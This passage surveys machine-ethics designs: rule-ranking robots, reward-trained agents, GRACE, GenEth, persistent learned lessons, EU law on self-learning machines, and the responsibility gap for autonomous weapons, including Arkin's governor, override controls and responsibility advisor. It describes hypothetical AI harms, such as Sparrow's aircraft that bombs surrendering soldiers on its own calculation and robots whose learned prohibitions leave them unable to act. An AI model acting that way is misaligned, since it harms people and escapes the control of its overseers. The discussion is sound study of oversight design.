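The robot's reason theory never had to change, because "Do not push people off bridges" was still the right rule. The failure came from the guarding network, which had never encountered a person on the right bridge and didn't rate the step onto it as risky. Retraining that network stopped the pushing. But the delivery network still steered the robot toward the right bridge, and when its preferred move was blocked, the robot often wandered into the water.

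Dargasz sees an advantage in being able to retrain one part at a time. When people began falling in at a different place, for instance, only the rescue network needed replacing. But someone has to work out which parts a change affects, and Dargasz admits that this may not be easy. This is a serious worry for a robot among real people, who move between many places. Training on more varied maps might have avoided both failures.

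### Learning from rewards alone

For comparison, Dargasz trained a single network that had no reasons, using a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and co-workers. It learns from one combined reward:

reward = delivery reward + w × (rescue reward − pushing penalty)

The method calculates the smallest weight w at which the best policy always puts the moral goals first. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the robot's usual starting position. Covering all positions required 3.56, because the weight had to be large enough to make a robot one step from its destination turn back for a drowning person.

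On the original map, this robot got better results than the one with reasons. It delivered every package, completed a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that a drowning person stayed afloat long enough for it to let the other person cross first. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait.

Dargasz replies that the network had learned quirks of one simulation that would mislead it elsewhere. That is fair about the waiting spot but less convincing about the bridge, since a sensible rescuer would also let someone cross when there is time. The robot with reasons can't do this, because its reasoning doesn't use probabilities. In a version where a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, and every run began in the hard case, it pushed people 450 times in 1,000 runs and completed a rescue in only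 413. Those figures are grounds to reconsider the ranking. Dargasz accepts that such a robot should, in principle, be able to take likely consequences into account.

One benefit of ignoring probabilities is that the ranked reasons give the same answer when the chance of drowning rises from 10 to 11 per cent, a difference that hardly matters morally. A network trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour. The reward method also adapted badly when the person moved to the right bridge. Its robot delivered 477 packages and pushed people 195 times, and Dargasz had to recalculate the weight and retrain the entire network. On a larger map with three bridges, the calculation of the weight passed its two-hour limit, while the robot with reasons completed the rescue in 568 of the 577 runs that called for one.

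Rewards can also produce confidence without good judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained language models on dilemmas built like the one at the bridge. A logic program had confirmed that either duty could be fulfilled alone, but not both together. Models that rewarded their own moral arguments became decisive but easily swayed.

### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the design to almost any AI system, including language models. GRACE divides the work between three modules and an outside adviser:

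- The moral module picks out the morally relevant facts, applies the reason theory and lists the permitted kinds of action, such as "report the risk".
- The decision-making module contains the original AI system, which chooses a specific action that serves its goal and fits the list.
- The guard checks that action and blocks it if it doesn't fit.
- The moral advisor, who may be a user, a committee or a body of agreed rules, objects to bad decisions and gives the reason.

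Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant, which they don't recommend building yet. It starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes, with the patient's wishes ranked higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

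The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes, because no wish was involved when the advisor made the correction. The moral module therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and the decision-making module has to choose between them. That module may well be a neural network whose workings nobody can inspect, in which case the least transparent part of the system makes the most serious decision in the example. Jahn and colleagues see some merit in this, since a network can estimate how likely the harm is.

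GRACE handles complaints better than the earlier design. When the advisor objects, the moral module checks whether the right action was on its list. If not, it revises its rules. If the list was correct but the system did something else, the moral module passes the complaint to the module responsible. This might have helped Dargasz's robot, whose networks made mistakes even though its reasons were correct.

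Only parts of GRACE exist. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing the complete system. They have not yet measured how much the moral checks slow a system down, how reliable it is in unfamiliar situations, or whether human overseers can give it usable advice. The bridge experiments did not test human advice, because the judge was a program that never contradicted itself.

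### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth, the program that sets different trade-offs between duties in different circumstances, learns from experts before the robot starts operating. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains the method with a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist gives each option a whole-number score for each duty, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy, and judges which option is better. GenEth subtracts one option's scores from the other's and looks for minimum differences (Δ) that fit every judgment.

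In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object and the new lane is clear. The ethicist says that the car should not take over. The options differ only in autonomy, by 2 points, so GenEth infers that one option is preferable to another if:

Δautonomy ≥ −1

In the second case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Doing so gains 2 points for lane-keeping and loses 2 for autonomy, so the first principle gives the wrong answer. GenEth replaces it with:

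Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

GenEth has changed its rule after a single counterexample, as the robot at the bridge did, but unlike the robot, it reworks the whole principle so that it still fits all the earlier cases.

Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four fields. The ethicists' answers matched those of the program, GenEth, 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four ethicists' answers matched GenEth's 95 times out of 112, or about 85 per cent. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) makes clear that the training cases were also ones on which ethicists already agreed.

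The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment, a question similar to the case of the woman and her heart tablet. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They consider medication reminders a safer field, and their answers there met with more agreement. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz later derived a principle from cases and ran it on both a simulated and a real robot (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018). In a version that Dennis and Fisher describe, a simulated Nao robot chose among six actions, including recharging itself.

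### How a correction can go wrong

A single correction can change too much. Suppose the care robot logs a refused tablet and tells nobody. It has two reasons for this: the woman refused, and it should not discuss her health aloud while a visitor is in the room. The care worker says it should have reported at once because she had missed three doses. Under Baum and colleagues' update, reporting now outranks both reasons, although the care worker objected only to the first. If speaking aloud is the quickest way to report next time, the robot may announce the missed doses in front of the visitor. The therapy assistant had the opposite problem because its correction changed too little.

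GenEth can overgeneralise too. The principle it learned from six driving cases treats either better lane-keeping or preventing harm as enough reason to choose an action. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, the principle favours taking control, which keeps the car in its lane, but also favours leaving the driver alone, which protects the child. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases can't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

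One version of Horty's logic partly solves this problem by letting reasons change the priority of other reasons. A robot using it could put rescue first only when the drowning person has little time left. Dargasz's robot uses the simpler version, in which the priorities are the same in every situation.

Conflicting corrections can leave the robot unable to act on either moral reason. Suppose one judge tells the robot at the bridge that it should have rescued the drowning person, and the next time a second judge tells it that it should have waited. The published update adds the second ranking without deleting the first, so δ₂ is above δ₁ and δ₁ is above δ₂. Each reason now defeats the other, so only the empty set of reasons passes Horty's test, and the robot continues its delivery without regard to anyone in danger. More corrections would not help, because the update ranks a reason only above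 those the robot has acted on, and it has acted on none. An order isn't supposed to contain such a loop, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

GenEth handles disagreement better because it detects when two identical cases have opposite verdicts and prompts the ethicist for a feature that separates them or a finer scale. For example, speeding to a hospital and speeding for fun look the same until someone adds a score for preventing harm to people. This works when the disagreement comes from a missing detail, but not when people have different values. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues give their robot cases drawn from several moral theories because there is no agreement on a single one.

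Like Arkin's governor, all these designs depend on correct facts. If the robot misses a fact that should trigger a rule, it won't apply the rule, however many times people have corrected it. The bridge simulation supplied labels such as "a person is in the water", so Dargasz's robot never had to tell a drowning person from a swimmer. The therapy assistant would have to recognise a foreseeable risk in a patient's own words, which may be far less direct than those in the example.

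### Fixed rules or learned ones

One argument for fixed rules is that they are easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning in machines should be open to verification, but a proof covers only the rules a robot had when the proof was run, so engineers would have to repeat it after each correction. Fixed rules also avoid the harm a robot could do while learning. A robot that starts with an empty reason theory learns to rescue drowning people only after it has ignored one, which would be intolerable outside a simulation.

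Jahn and colleagues argue that designers who use fixed rules have to account for the full moral complexity of a situation in advance, which is hardly possible for general-purpose systems. The case of the smart home that failed to evacuate anyone supports this argument. People are also used to explaining what someone did wrong and why, so a care worker could correct a reason theory without learning to program.

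Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics in Robots*, goes much further and proposes that engineers write no ethical rules at all. In this view, a robot should learn ethics as a child does, through its body, by imitation and by trial and error with people. Pitti concedes that such a robot must be allowed to act and perhaps fail. The comparison with children is weak here, because a toddler's limited strength limits the harm its mistakes can do. The proposal is also speculative, and it lacks the written reasons that let people find and correct a mistake in a reason theory.

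Several researchers prefer to combine built-in principles with learning. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a customer-service system that starts with a company's general code of ethics and learns the missing detailed rules from conversations with customers. Dargasz suggests giving a robot initial reasons that many ethical theories support, then refining them through feedback.

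A mixture of fixed and learned rules seems the most defensible choice for the robot in the flat. Its designers could fix the rule against forcing medicine on anyone, and the robot could learn from the care worker's corrections how many missed doses justify a report. However, the published update does not protect any rule, so one careless correction made while the robot was respecting a refusal could rank another reason above the ban on force. The designers would have to mark that ban as one that no correction can outrank.

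## What a robot should remember, and who may change it

Designers have to decide where the robot stores a rule such as the ban on forced medicine, and who may edit it, to protect the rule from a careless correction. Arkin's governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing that memory takes "two-key permission", so no one can do it alone. The short-term memory holds only one mission's orders.

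The long-term memory contains only prohibitions, and every obligation to attack is in the short-term memory. When a mission ends, an order such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" lapses, while the ban on damaging hospitals stays. The governor permits an attack only if some obligation applies, so a robot that lost its short-term memory could not fire. This failure is safe in a weapon, but a care robot that lost its instructions for the week might stop bringing medication.

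The lock on long-term memory doesn't stop operators from overriding a rule through the field that switches it on or off, so somebody could disable a law of war without editing it. Arkin's design therefore requires two people to sign off on an override, according to Communications of the ACM, and military lawyers receive a report of it to review after the mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a program called the responsibility advisor, which shows operators what has changed in the stored rules and makes them explicitly accept the changes before they use the robot.

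### The step that nobody built

These safeguards cover changes that people make, but the design also let the robot's own failures change its rules. Arkin and Briggs divide the ethical adaptor into two parts, reflection after a mission and restriction during it, but they give formulas only for the restriction. The restriction uses a guilt variable, which lasts only until people have reviewed the mission. Arkin and colleagues explain that an operator who overrides it earlier must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

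Reflection was supposed to turn what the reviewers learned into new prohibitions. In his 2009 final report to the US Army, Arkin lists the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt mechanism as implemented, but not reflection. Unless the reviewers changed something by hand, the helicopter that killed civilians in two strikes would start its next mission with the same damage estimator and map.

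Suppose the group had built it, and the reviewers found that the map showed occupied houses as empty. They might add a rule against bombing near any building that the robot's own sensors had not checked within the past hour. The rule would have to outlast the mission, so it would belong in long-term memory with the laws of war, and removing it would take two keys. That is very permanent for a lesson about one bad map, but the design has no store for a rule that should last only three months.

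### If the robot forgets

A robot's persistent knowledge is the rules, models and lessons it keeps after the task or mission in which they were stored. The obvious reason to have it is that a robot that loses its lessons will repeat its mistakes. Alternatively, engineers can study the failure and fix the next version, leaving the robot unchanged. This works when a manufacturer hears about each failure and can afford to investigate it, but it may never investigate why a care home's robot keeps waking one resident at six.

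Two studies from October 2026 measured the effects of lasting lessons on task skills, such as stacking cubes or looking up facts, but not on moral judgement.

In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a playbook, a text file of advice that is kept between attempts. One copy of a language model reads the playbook and sets the next subgoal. A second copy uses camera images to pick the exact spot and angle for the gripper, and ordinary software calculates the motion. Between rounds of attempts, a refiner reads the first copy's decisions and the reports that copy received, then edits the playbook. The model and the motion software stay the same throughout.

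The researchers ran 40 simulated tabletop tasks once with each version of the playbook:

| Playbook | Simple tasks solved (of 21) | Moderate (of 13) | Complex (of 6) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| First revision | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Second revision | 15 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| Third revision | 16 | 4 | 2 | 22 |

By the end, all of the improvement was in the simple tasks. The gain was only three tasks, which could be partly luck, and the playbook's lessons came from the same 40 tasks used to test it.

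Results on a real arm were better. It learned to put a cube in a tray, then stacked one cube on another at the first attempt using the same playbook, and pressed a button at the second attempt. Lee and colleagues froze the playbook after the first success on each task, and the arm then succeeded in all 25 trials of each. Those 75 successes show that a playbook can work reliably once people freeze it, but not whether it would stay reliable if the robot kept rewriting it at work.

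### Where to keep a lesson

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares places to store a lesson. Its agents were software with no robot body that searched the web, ran programs and handled office tasks. A lesson can go into the model's context (the text it reads while working), its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the surrounding software, such as a shared file of advice that the agent loads when needed.

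Self-Direction stores lessons from failures in weights. After a failure, the model writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. A training program turns these into an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model without changing the original ones. When the agent later fails at a similar task, a router compares the task descriptions and loads the closest adapter for a second try. If that fails too, the agent makes a last attempt without the adapter.

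On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the agent alone answered 38.8 per cent correctly. Self-Direction raised this to 55.8 per cent, about ten points more than putting the same reflections into the context. Kansal and colleagues also compared how many of the initial failures each kind of storage put right:

| How the agent stored its lessons | Failures put right |
|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each failure | 27.7% |
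| A shared text file | 18.1% |
| One adapter for all failures together | 14.6% or 16.7%, depending on its size |
| An adapter from a deliberately unrelated failure | 9.6% |

The first row flatters the adapters somewhat. Of its 28 recoveries, 7 came from the last attempt, after the agent had unloaded the adapter.

The most useful test of the argument about forgetting followed 185 past mistakes through three further encounters. Agents with and without stored lessons had the same number of attempts each time. Of the mistakes that an agent corrected at the first encounter, 67.3 per cent stayed corrected through the third with stored lessons, compared with 42.9 per cent without. So forgetting does lead to repeated errors. But even with stored lessons, about a third of the corrections did not last, and agents solved only 18.9 per cent of the 185 mistakes at all three encounters.

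In Self-Direction, the agent also always makes its first attempt without an adapter, so a bad lesson can't spoil something it already does well. If that attempt fails on a research question, the agent has only wasted an attempt. A care robot built this way would leave a sick woman alone again and consult its lesson only afterwards. A moral lesson has to apply the first time, so the robot would have to give up this protection.

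A care worker can read "report after two missed doses" and object to it, but nobody can read an adapter of about 85 megabytes. The percentages don't reflect this advantage of text. Kansal and colleagues acknowledge that written lessons stay readable and carry over to other models, while an adapter works only with the model that produced it. But the lessons from 101 GAIA failures came to about 362,000 tokens (word fragments), more than the model could read at once. I expect this limit to matter less for moral rules, because nobody could check a care robot's moral lessons if there were thousands of them.

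### When the lesson is wrong

Suppose the woman refuses her tablet, the robot logs it, and she collapses that evening. The staff blame the missed dose and teach the robot to report every first refusal. A week later a blood test shows that she had an infection. If no record links the new rule to that evening, nobody will think to remove it. The mistake is also hard to notice from later cases, because once the robot reports every refusal, the staff never see what would have happened if it had waited.

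A robot with persistent knowledge will keep applying a rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, even if the rule is silly. Defenders of persistent knowledge can fairly reply that staff manuals are also full of such rules, but the people who use those manuals can ignore the silly ones.

Expiry dates help with some lessons. A note about one resident's habits could lapse after a month unless somebody renews it. But a lesson about a rare danger, such as a gas leak, might expire before the danger returned. For rare dangers, it works better to attach each lesson to the case that produced it, since a reviewer who learns about the infection can then find every rule that came from the collapse.

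A robot can also make mistakes in choosing when a lesson applies. In Kansal and colleagues' test, an adapter from an unrelated failure did worse than trying again. Their router kept lessons from the three sets of tasks apart when it required a similarity score of at least 0.55. That worked because research questions and terminal commands use different words. A similarity score might not separate "resident refuses heart tablet" from "resident refuses vitamin tablet", which have nearly the same wording but differ in a morally important way.

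### One mistake in a thousand homes

Copying a lesson to other robots spreads its effects, good or bad. If the rule about first refusals is copied to robots in 1,000 flats, and one resident in 50 refuses a tablet on a given day, care workers get 20 needless reports a day and 20 people lose some control over their own treatment. If the lesson had stayed on the original robot, it would have affected only one woman.

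By the same arithmetic, copying helps when the lesson is right, because 999 robots can avoid a mistake that one has made. A fleet can also expose a bad lesson sooner. If a rule goes wrong on one morning in 100, a single robot will take about three months to show it, but 100 robots will produce about one case a day. It is sensible to try a new lesson on a few closely supervised robots before the rest receive it. The people in those few flats still face some risk because they are taking part in a trial, and someone should ask them first.

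Robots shouldn't share lessons that apply only in one place, such as "Speak up, she is deaf in her left ear," which is true in one flat. A rule can also be local in a less obvious way if it depends on how quickly a care home answers reports, since one home may answer within minutes and another the next day.

### Old proofs and new rules

Engineers would have to repeat their tests and proofs each time the robot learned a rule. Bremner and colleagues' model checker needed three days for three tasks. If each new proof took that long, a robot that received a correction every day would never have an up-to-date proof.

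Designers can avoid some of this work by limiting what a lesson may do. Let P(s) be the actions that the fixed rules permit in situation s, and L(s) the actions that learned rules forbid. The robot then chooses from:

choices(s) = P(s) − L(s)

Whatever the robot learns, it chooses only from the permitted actions P(s). If engineers have proved that no sequence of permitted actions ever forces medicine on anyone, the proof still holds after every new prohibition. But it must cover all permitted actions, not only the ones the robot used to prefer, because a new prohibition pushes the robot towards actions it seldom took before. Some safe action, such as stopping, must also always remain permitted.

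Learned prohibitions can break guarantees that the robot *will* do something. A proof that it always reports a third missed dose fails if a learned rule forbids reporting at night. In the simulated smart home, a prohibition kept the system from evacuating anyone. Care robots have many duties to act, so limiting lessons to prohibitions saves less work for them than it would for a weapon.

Engineers can check what a proof can't cover by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after each change. Lee and colleagues' table shows the kind of problem such tests catch. The third revision added instructions for the arm to check the original stack before declaring a task finished and to confirm from observation that an object had turned. Both instructions are sensible, yet the arm solved two fewer moderate tasks than before. The arm attempted each task only once, so the drop may be chance, which is a reason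 to run each test several times.

### Rules that only tighten

Arkin's guilt variable can only remove options during a mission. A designer might apply the same principle to lasting rules, which would seem to prevent any lesson from making the robot more dangerous.

After a few years, such a robot may be unable to do its job. The care robot might learn, from three separate complaints, not to remind anyone more than twice, not to discuss medicine in front of visitors and not to call the care worker after ten at night. Each rule is reasonable. But if the woman has refused twice, her sister is staying and it is after ten, the robot can only log the missed dose, although nobody decided that it should do nothing more in that situation.

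Some rules therefore have to loosen. For example, the first revision of the RobotUse playbook removed a restriction that allowed the gripper to turn only about a vertical axis, because it ruled out a pose the arm needed. That was the right change for picking up cubes. But the same procedure would be alarming if the restriction in the way were "do not reach across a person", because a rule that protects someone and a rule that is merely inconvenient look the same in the record of failed attempts.

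People can also misuse the ability to loosen a robot's rules. Every report from the care robot makes work for somebody, so a short-staffed home has a reason to raise the number of missed doses that triggers a report. A commander under pressure has a reason to switch off a prohibition. Either could do harm without acting in bad faith.

The usual compromise lets the robot tighten its own rules but requires a person to approve any loosening. This works fairly well for an armed robot, though banning a precise bomb can leave it with only a less precise missile. It works badly for a care robot, because most changes tighten one duty and loosen another. For example, reporting after two missed doses instead of three protects a patient's health but reduces her control over her life. If any loss of protection counts as loosening, nearly every change will need approval. That may be correct, but it leaves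 the robot very little freedom to learn by itself.

Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, suggest specifying in each goal whether the system may modify it. A system that can't reach a fixed goal would tell a person so and list what it can achieve instead. On the evening with the sister, the robot could report that its rules don't let it follow up the missed dose, which is far more useful than just logging it. Dusparic and Cardozo also argue that researchers should work out how to encode ethical rules before they let systems direct themselves completely.

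### What the robot keeps about people

A robot can't learn from a refusal without recording it. Over a year, the robot's record in the flat would include when the woman takes her medicine, who visits and how often she seems confused. Relatives in a dispute over her money might want this record, and so might an insurer.

Records of conduct can also be unfair. If the delivery robot in Briggs's example stores "Bob is unreliable" and a thief turns out to have taken the missing parcel, Bob carries the blame for as long as the entry lasts, and he may never learn that it exists.

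One remedy is for the robot to keep the rule it learned and delete its record of the episode. The rule "Do not discuss medicine in front of visitors" contains nothing about the woman. But a reviewer needs the record to discover that a rule came from a misread case. A workable arrangement might keep the record inside the flat for a fixed time, let the woman see it, and send only the rule to other robots. The review would have to happen before the record is deleted.

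Removing one person's share is difficult if one set of weights holds everything. Separate adapters or lines of text are easy to delete, and in Kansal and colleagues' tests, separate adapters also worked better than pooled ones.

### Versions and keys

Lee and colleagues' playbook has a version history. The software computes a hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and records which version each attempt used. After an accident, an investigator could establish which rules the robot had at the time and restore an earlier set. Keeping this history takes few resources, and there seems to be little reason to build a learning robot without it. However, restoring an earlier version can bring back faults that later lessons had fixed.

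Human approval is harder to do well. Two keys protect against one reckless or malicious person, but less against a mistake that both people would make. Dennis and Fisher, for example, both overlooked the rule about the lights in the smart home. If 500 robots each propose one change a week and a careful review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 83 hours a week, which is more than two full-time jobs. Reviewers with less time will start to approve changes without reading them. Showing them the cases in which the robot would act differently, as well as the new wording, would probably help more than adding a third key.

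Who approves a change also matters. Arkin's keys belong to the military, which is answerable for the weapon. In the flat, the manufacturer understands the software, the care worker knows the medicine, and the woman has to live with the result. She could reasonably decide how often the robot reminds her, but she shouldn't be able to change what it does for other residents. Nobody else should be able to remove her right to refuse.

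### European rules on machines that keep learning

The AI Act of 2024 is one of two EU laws that deal directly with products that go on learning after sale. It requires makers of high-risk systems to have them assessed before sale, and again after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system learns don't count as one if the maker defined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. For instance, a maker could declare that its robot may learn to report after anything from one to four missed doses. A robot that learned to stop reporting altogether would be outside the declared range.

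The Act also requires makers to limit feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. The rule about first refusals is close to such a loop, because it prevents the robot from ever seeing evidence against the rule.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The same agreement leaves AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Arkin's helicopter.

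The Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027 and is stricter about learned changes. Its safety requirements forbid a machine or its operators from changing the settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-learning machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five years. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the machine before sale.

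Much of this matches the safeguards above, including fixed limits, version records and a way to reverse changes. But the regulation concerns health and safety, and many of the care robot's moral rules concern other matters. The regulation would clearly cover a lesson that made the robot crush a hand, but a lesson that made it report a competent woman's every refusal might count as safe, and the maker could let the robot learn it.

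## Who is responsible when the module fails

A robot can stay within every legal limit on what it may learn and still hurt someone. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm for which someone should answer, yet it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives a stricter definition with three conditions: a machine that can decide and act, but isn't a moral agent, performs an action; nobody is responsible for that action; and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A flood doesn't create a gap under this definition because no agent caused it.

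### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If someone burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery. It then runs into a small child, though the manufacturer did not program it to gallop and the parents did not ask it to.

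Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combined, the two papers give roughly this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns or chooses for itself cannot foresee or control some of its actions.
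3. They are therefore not responsible for the harm that those actions cause.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, and that morality and law will therefore have to adapt.

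Most of the dispute is about the people in steps 2 and 3. Sparrow considers the programmers first. They may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyers take on the risk. And blaming the programmers for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But shells don't choose where to land, and Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices.

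### What a moral module changes

A module with fixed, written rules makes a robot easier to predict. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a program that stores its facts and rules as readable symbols, and contrasts this with neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer by testing. Anyone who reads the ethical governor's rule on cultural property can predict that the aircraft will hold fire at a cemetery. If the governor permits an attack because a prohibition is missing, investigators can look for the person who left it out.

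The governor's decisions also depend on the facts it receives. If those facts come from a neural network that recognises buildings, much of the unpredictability returns, because the person who wrote the rules could foresee what the robot would do given the facts, but not which facts it would get wrong.

Learning after deployment makes prediction even harder. Matthias points out that a reinforcement learner has to make mistakes while it works, because it improves by trying things out. Changes to a reason theory are easier to read because they affect one rule or ranking at a time, but this helps only if somebody reads each change before the robot acts on it. In response to Matthias's argument, Arkin and colleagues restricted their own design so that the ethical adaptor would change only explicit constraints, and never during a mission.

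In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) object that such measures miss Sparrow's point, because a constrained robot no longer has the autonomy that worried him. The objection holds for the aircraft Sparrow imagined, which can reject its own rules. But if building a more limited machine avoids a moral dilemma, engineers have a good reason to build it.

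### Answering for the risk

Himmelreich challenges the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome x if some order is available to them such that, in all relevantly similar situations:

order given → x happens, and order not given → x does not happen

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakenly bombs surrendering soldiers. The commander didn't control that outcome, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the drone to bomb someone else or nobody. But the commander did control a broader outcome, which Himmelreich describes as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", and so in effect controlled the risk.

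Two of his examples support this. In one, a killer has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In the other, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The leader wanted both to survive and may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for the decision to attempt the rescue.

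The broader outcome is a strange thing to control, since "some or none" will be true of any flight. Controlling it seems to amount to controlling whether the drone takes off, and Sparrow never denied that officers control that. Himmelreich's argument is stronger as a claim about what someone should answer for. Sparrow accepts that officers answer for stray artillery shells but thinks a weapon's ability to choose matters. But if a shell and a drone each kill a bystander in one strike out of 100, an officer who knows this takes the same risk with both.

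Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking the risk that killed those particular soldiers, but doesn't conclude that the commander is responsible for their deaths. The soldiers' families might find this distinction hard to accept. Some philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the deaths too, by tracing them back to the order, which the commander did control.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that our ordinary ideas about responsibility are adequate for such machines, partly because designers and users are responsible for risks they knowingly take. That reason applies only if somebody knows the risk. If a care provider has evidence that its robots misjudge one refusal in 1,000, and they handle 2,000 refusals a year, it should expect about two mistakes a year and is knowingly taking that risk. But if the robots revise their rules every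 week, last year's error rate is little help in predicting next month's. The provider might still be at fault, but for using robots in people's homes when nobody had measured how dangerous they had become.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's group wanted to settle who would answer for a mission before it began. Their responsibility advisor, which they partly built in the MissionLab simulator, takes the operator through five steps:

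1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The program checks these against a server that stands in for a military network.
2. The operator selects a mission from a library. The prototype assumes that a commander has already approved everything in it.
3. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain language, and the operator accepts them one at a time. With each comes a related case from the news, the laws of war that apply and a rating of how relevant the case is.
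4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the ethical governor.

The operator reviews every obligation but only the prohibitions that have changed, because training is supposed to cover the rest. This division is sensible because the obligations authorise the robot to kill. Unlike the prototype, the full design would show operators what ethicists thought of similar past missions. It would also require the people who wrote the rules and those who translated them into code to accept responsibility for their work, whereas only the operator has to sign in the prototype.

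Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing an untrained user. One was the cemetery scenario. The other came from a video in which a helicopter crew fires on three men planting a roadside bomb and is then told to kill the one who is wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The group planned experiments on the more important question of whether operators who use it follow the laws of war more closely.

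An operator can also overrule the governor during a mission:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately, but two people must authorise a forbidden one, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The program first lists each prohibition the attack would break, with the reasoning behind it, and the operator has to tick them off individually. It then logs the override and immediately notifies international authorities and the military lawyers. If a person fires the weapon directly and the program detects a violation, it displays a warning and requires a second pull of the trigger. Arkin and colleagues suspected it might be wiser to leave out the power to permit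 forbidden attacks, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

The table follows a logical function called exclusive or, which reverses the governor's decision whenever the override is on. This could be dangerous if a programmer implemented it literally. Suppose an operator stops an approved attack and leaves the override on. If the target then drives up to a hospital, the governor changes its decision to "hold fire", but the formula reverses that decision and lets the robot fire. Two separate controls would avoid this problem. Arkin described the system this way to Communications of the ACM, with a negative override "like a big red button" and a positive one for insisting on an attack.

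### What a signature can do

Champagne and Tonkens believe that someone can close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance, even for Sparrow's aircraft. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high military or political rank agrees to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. That person needs no causal link to the harm beyond the agreement itself. They compare this to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks. In return for the prestige of the office, its holder would have to accept the blame. Champagne and Tonkens argue only that someone could fairly take responsibility for the weapons, and they don't endorse the weapons themselves.

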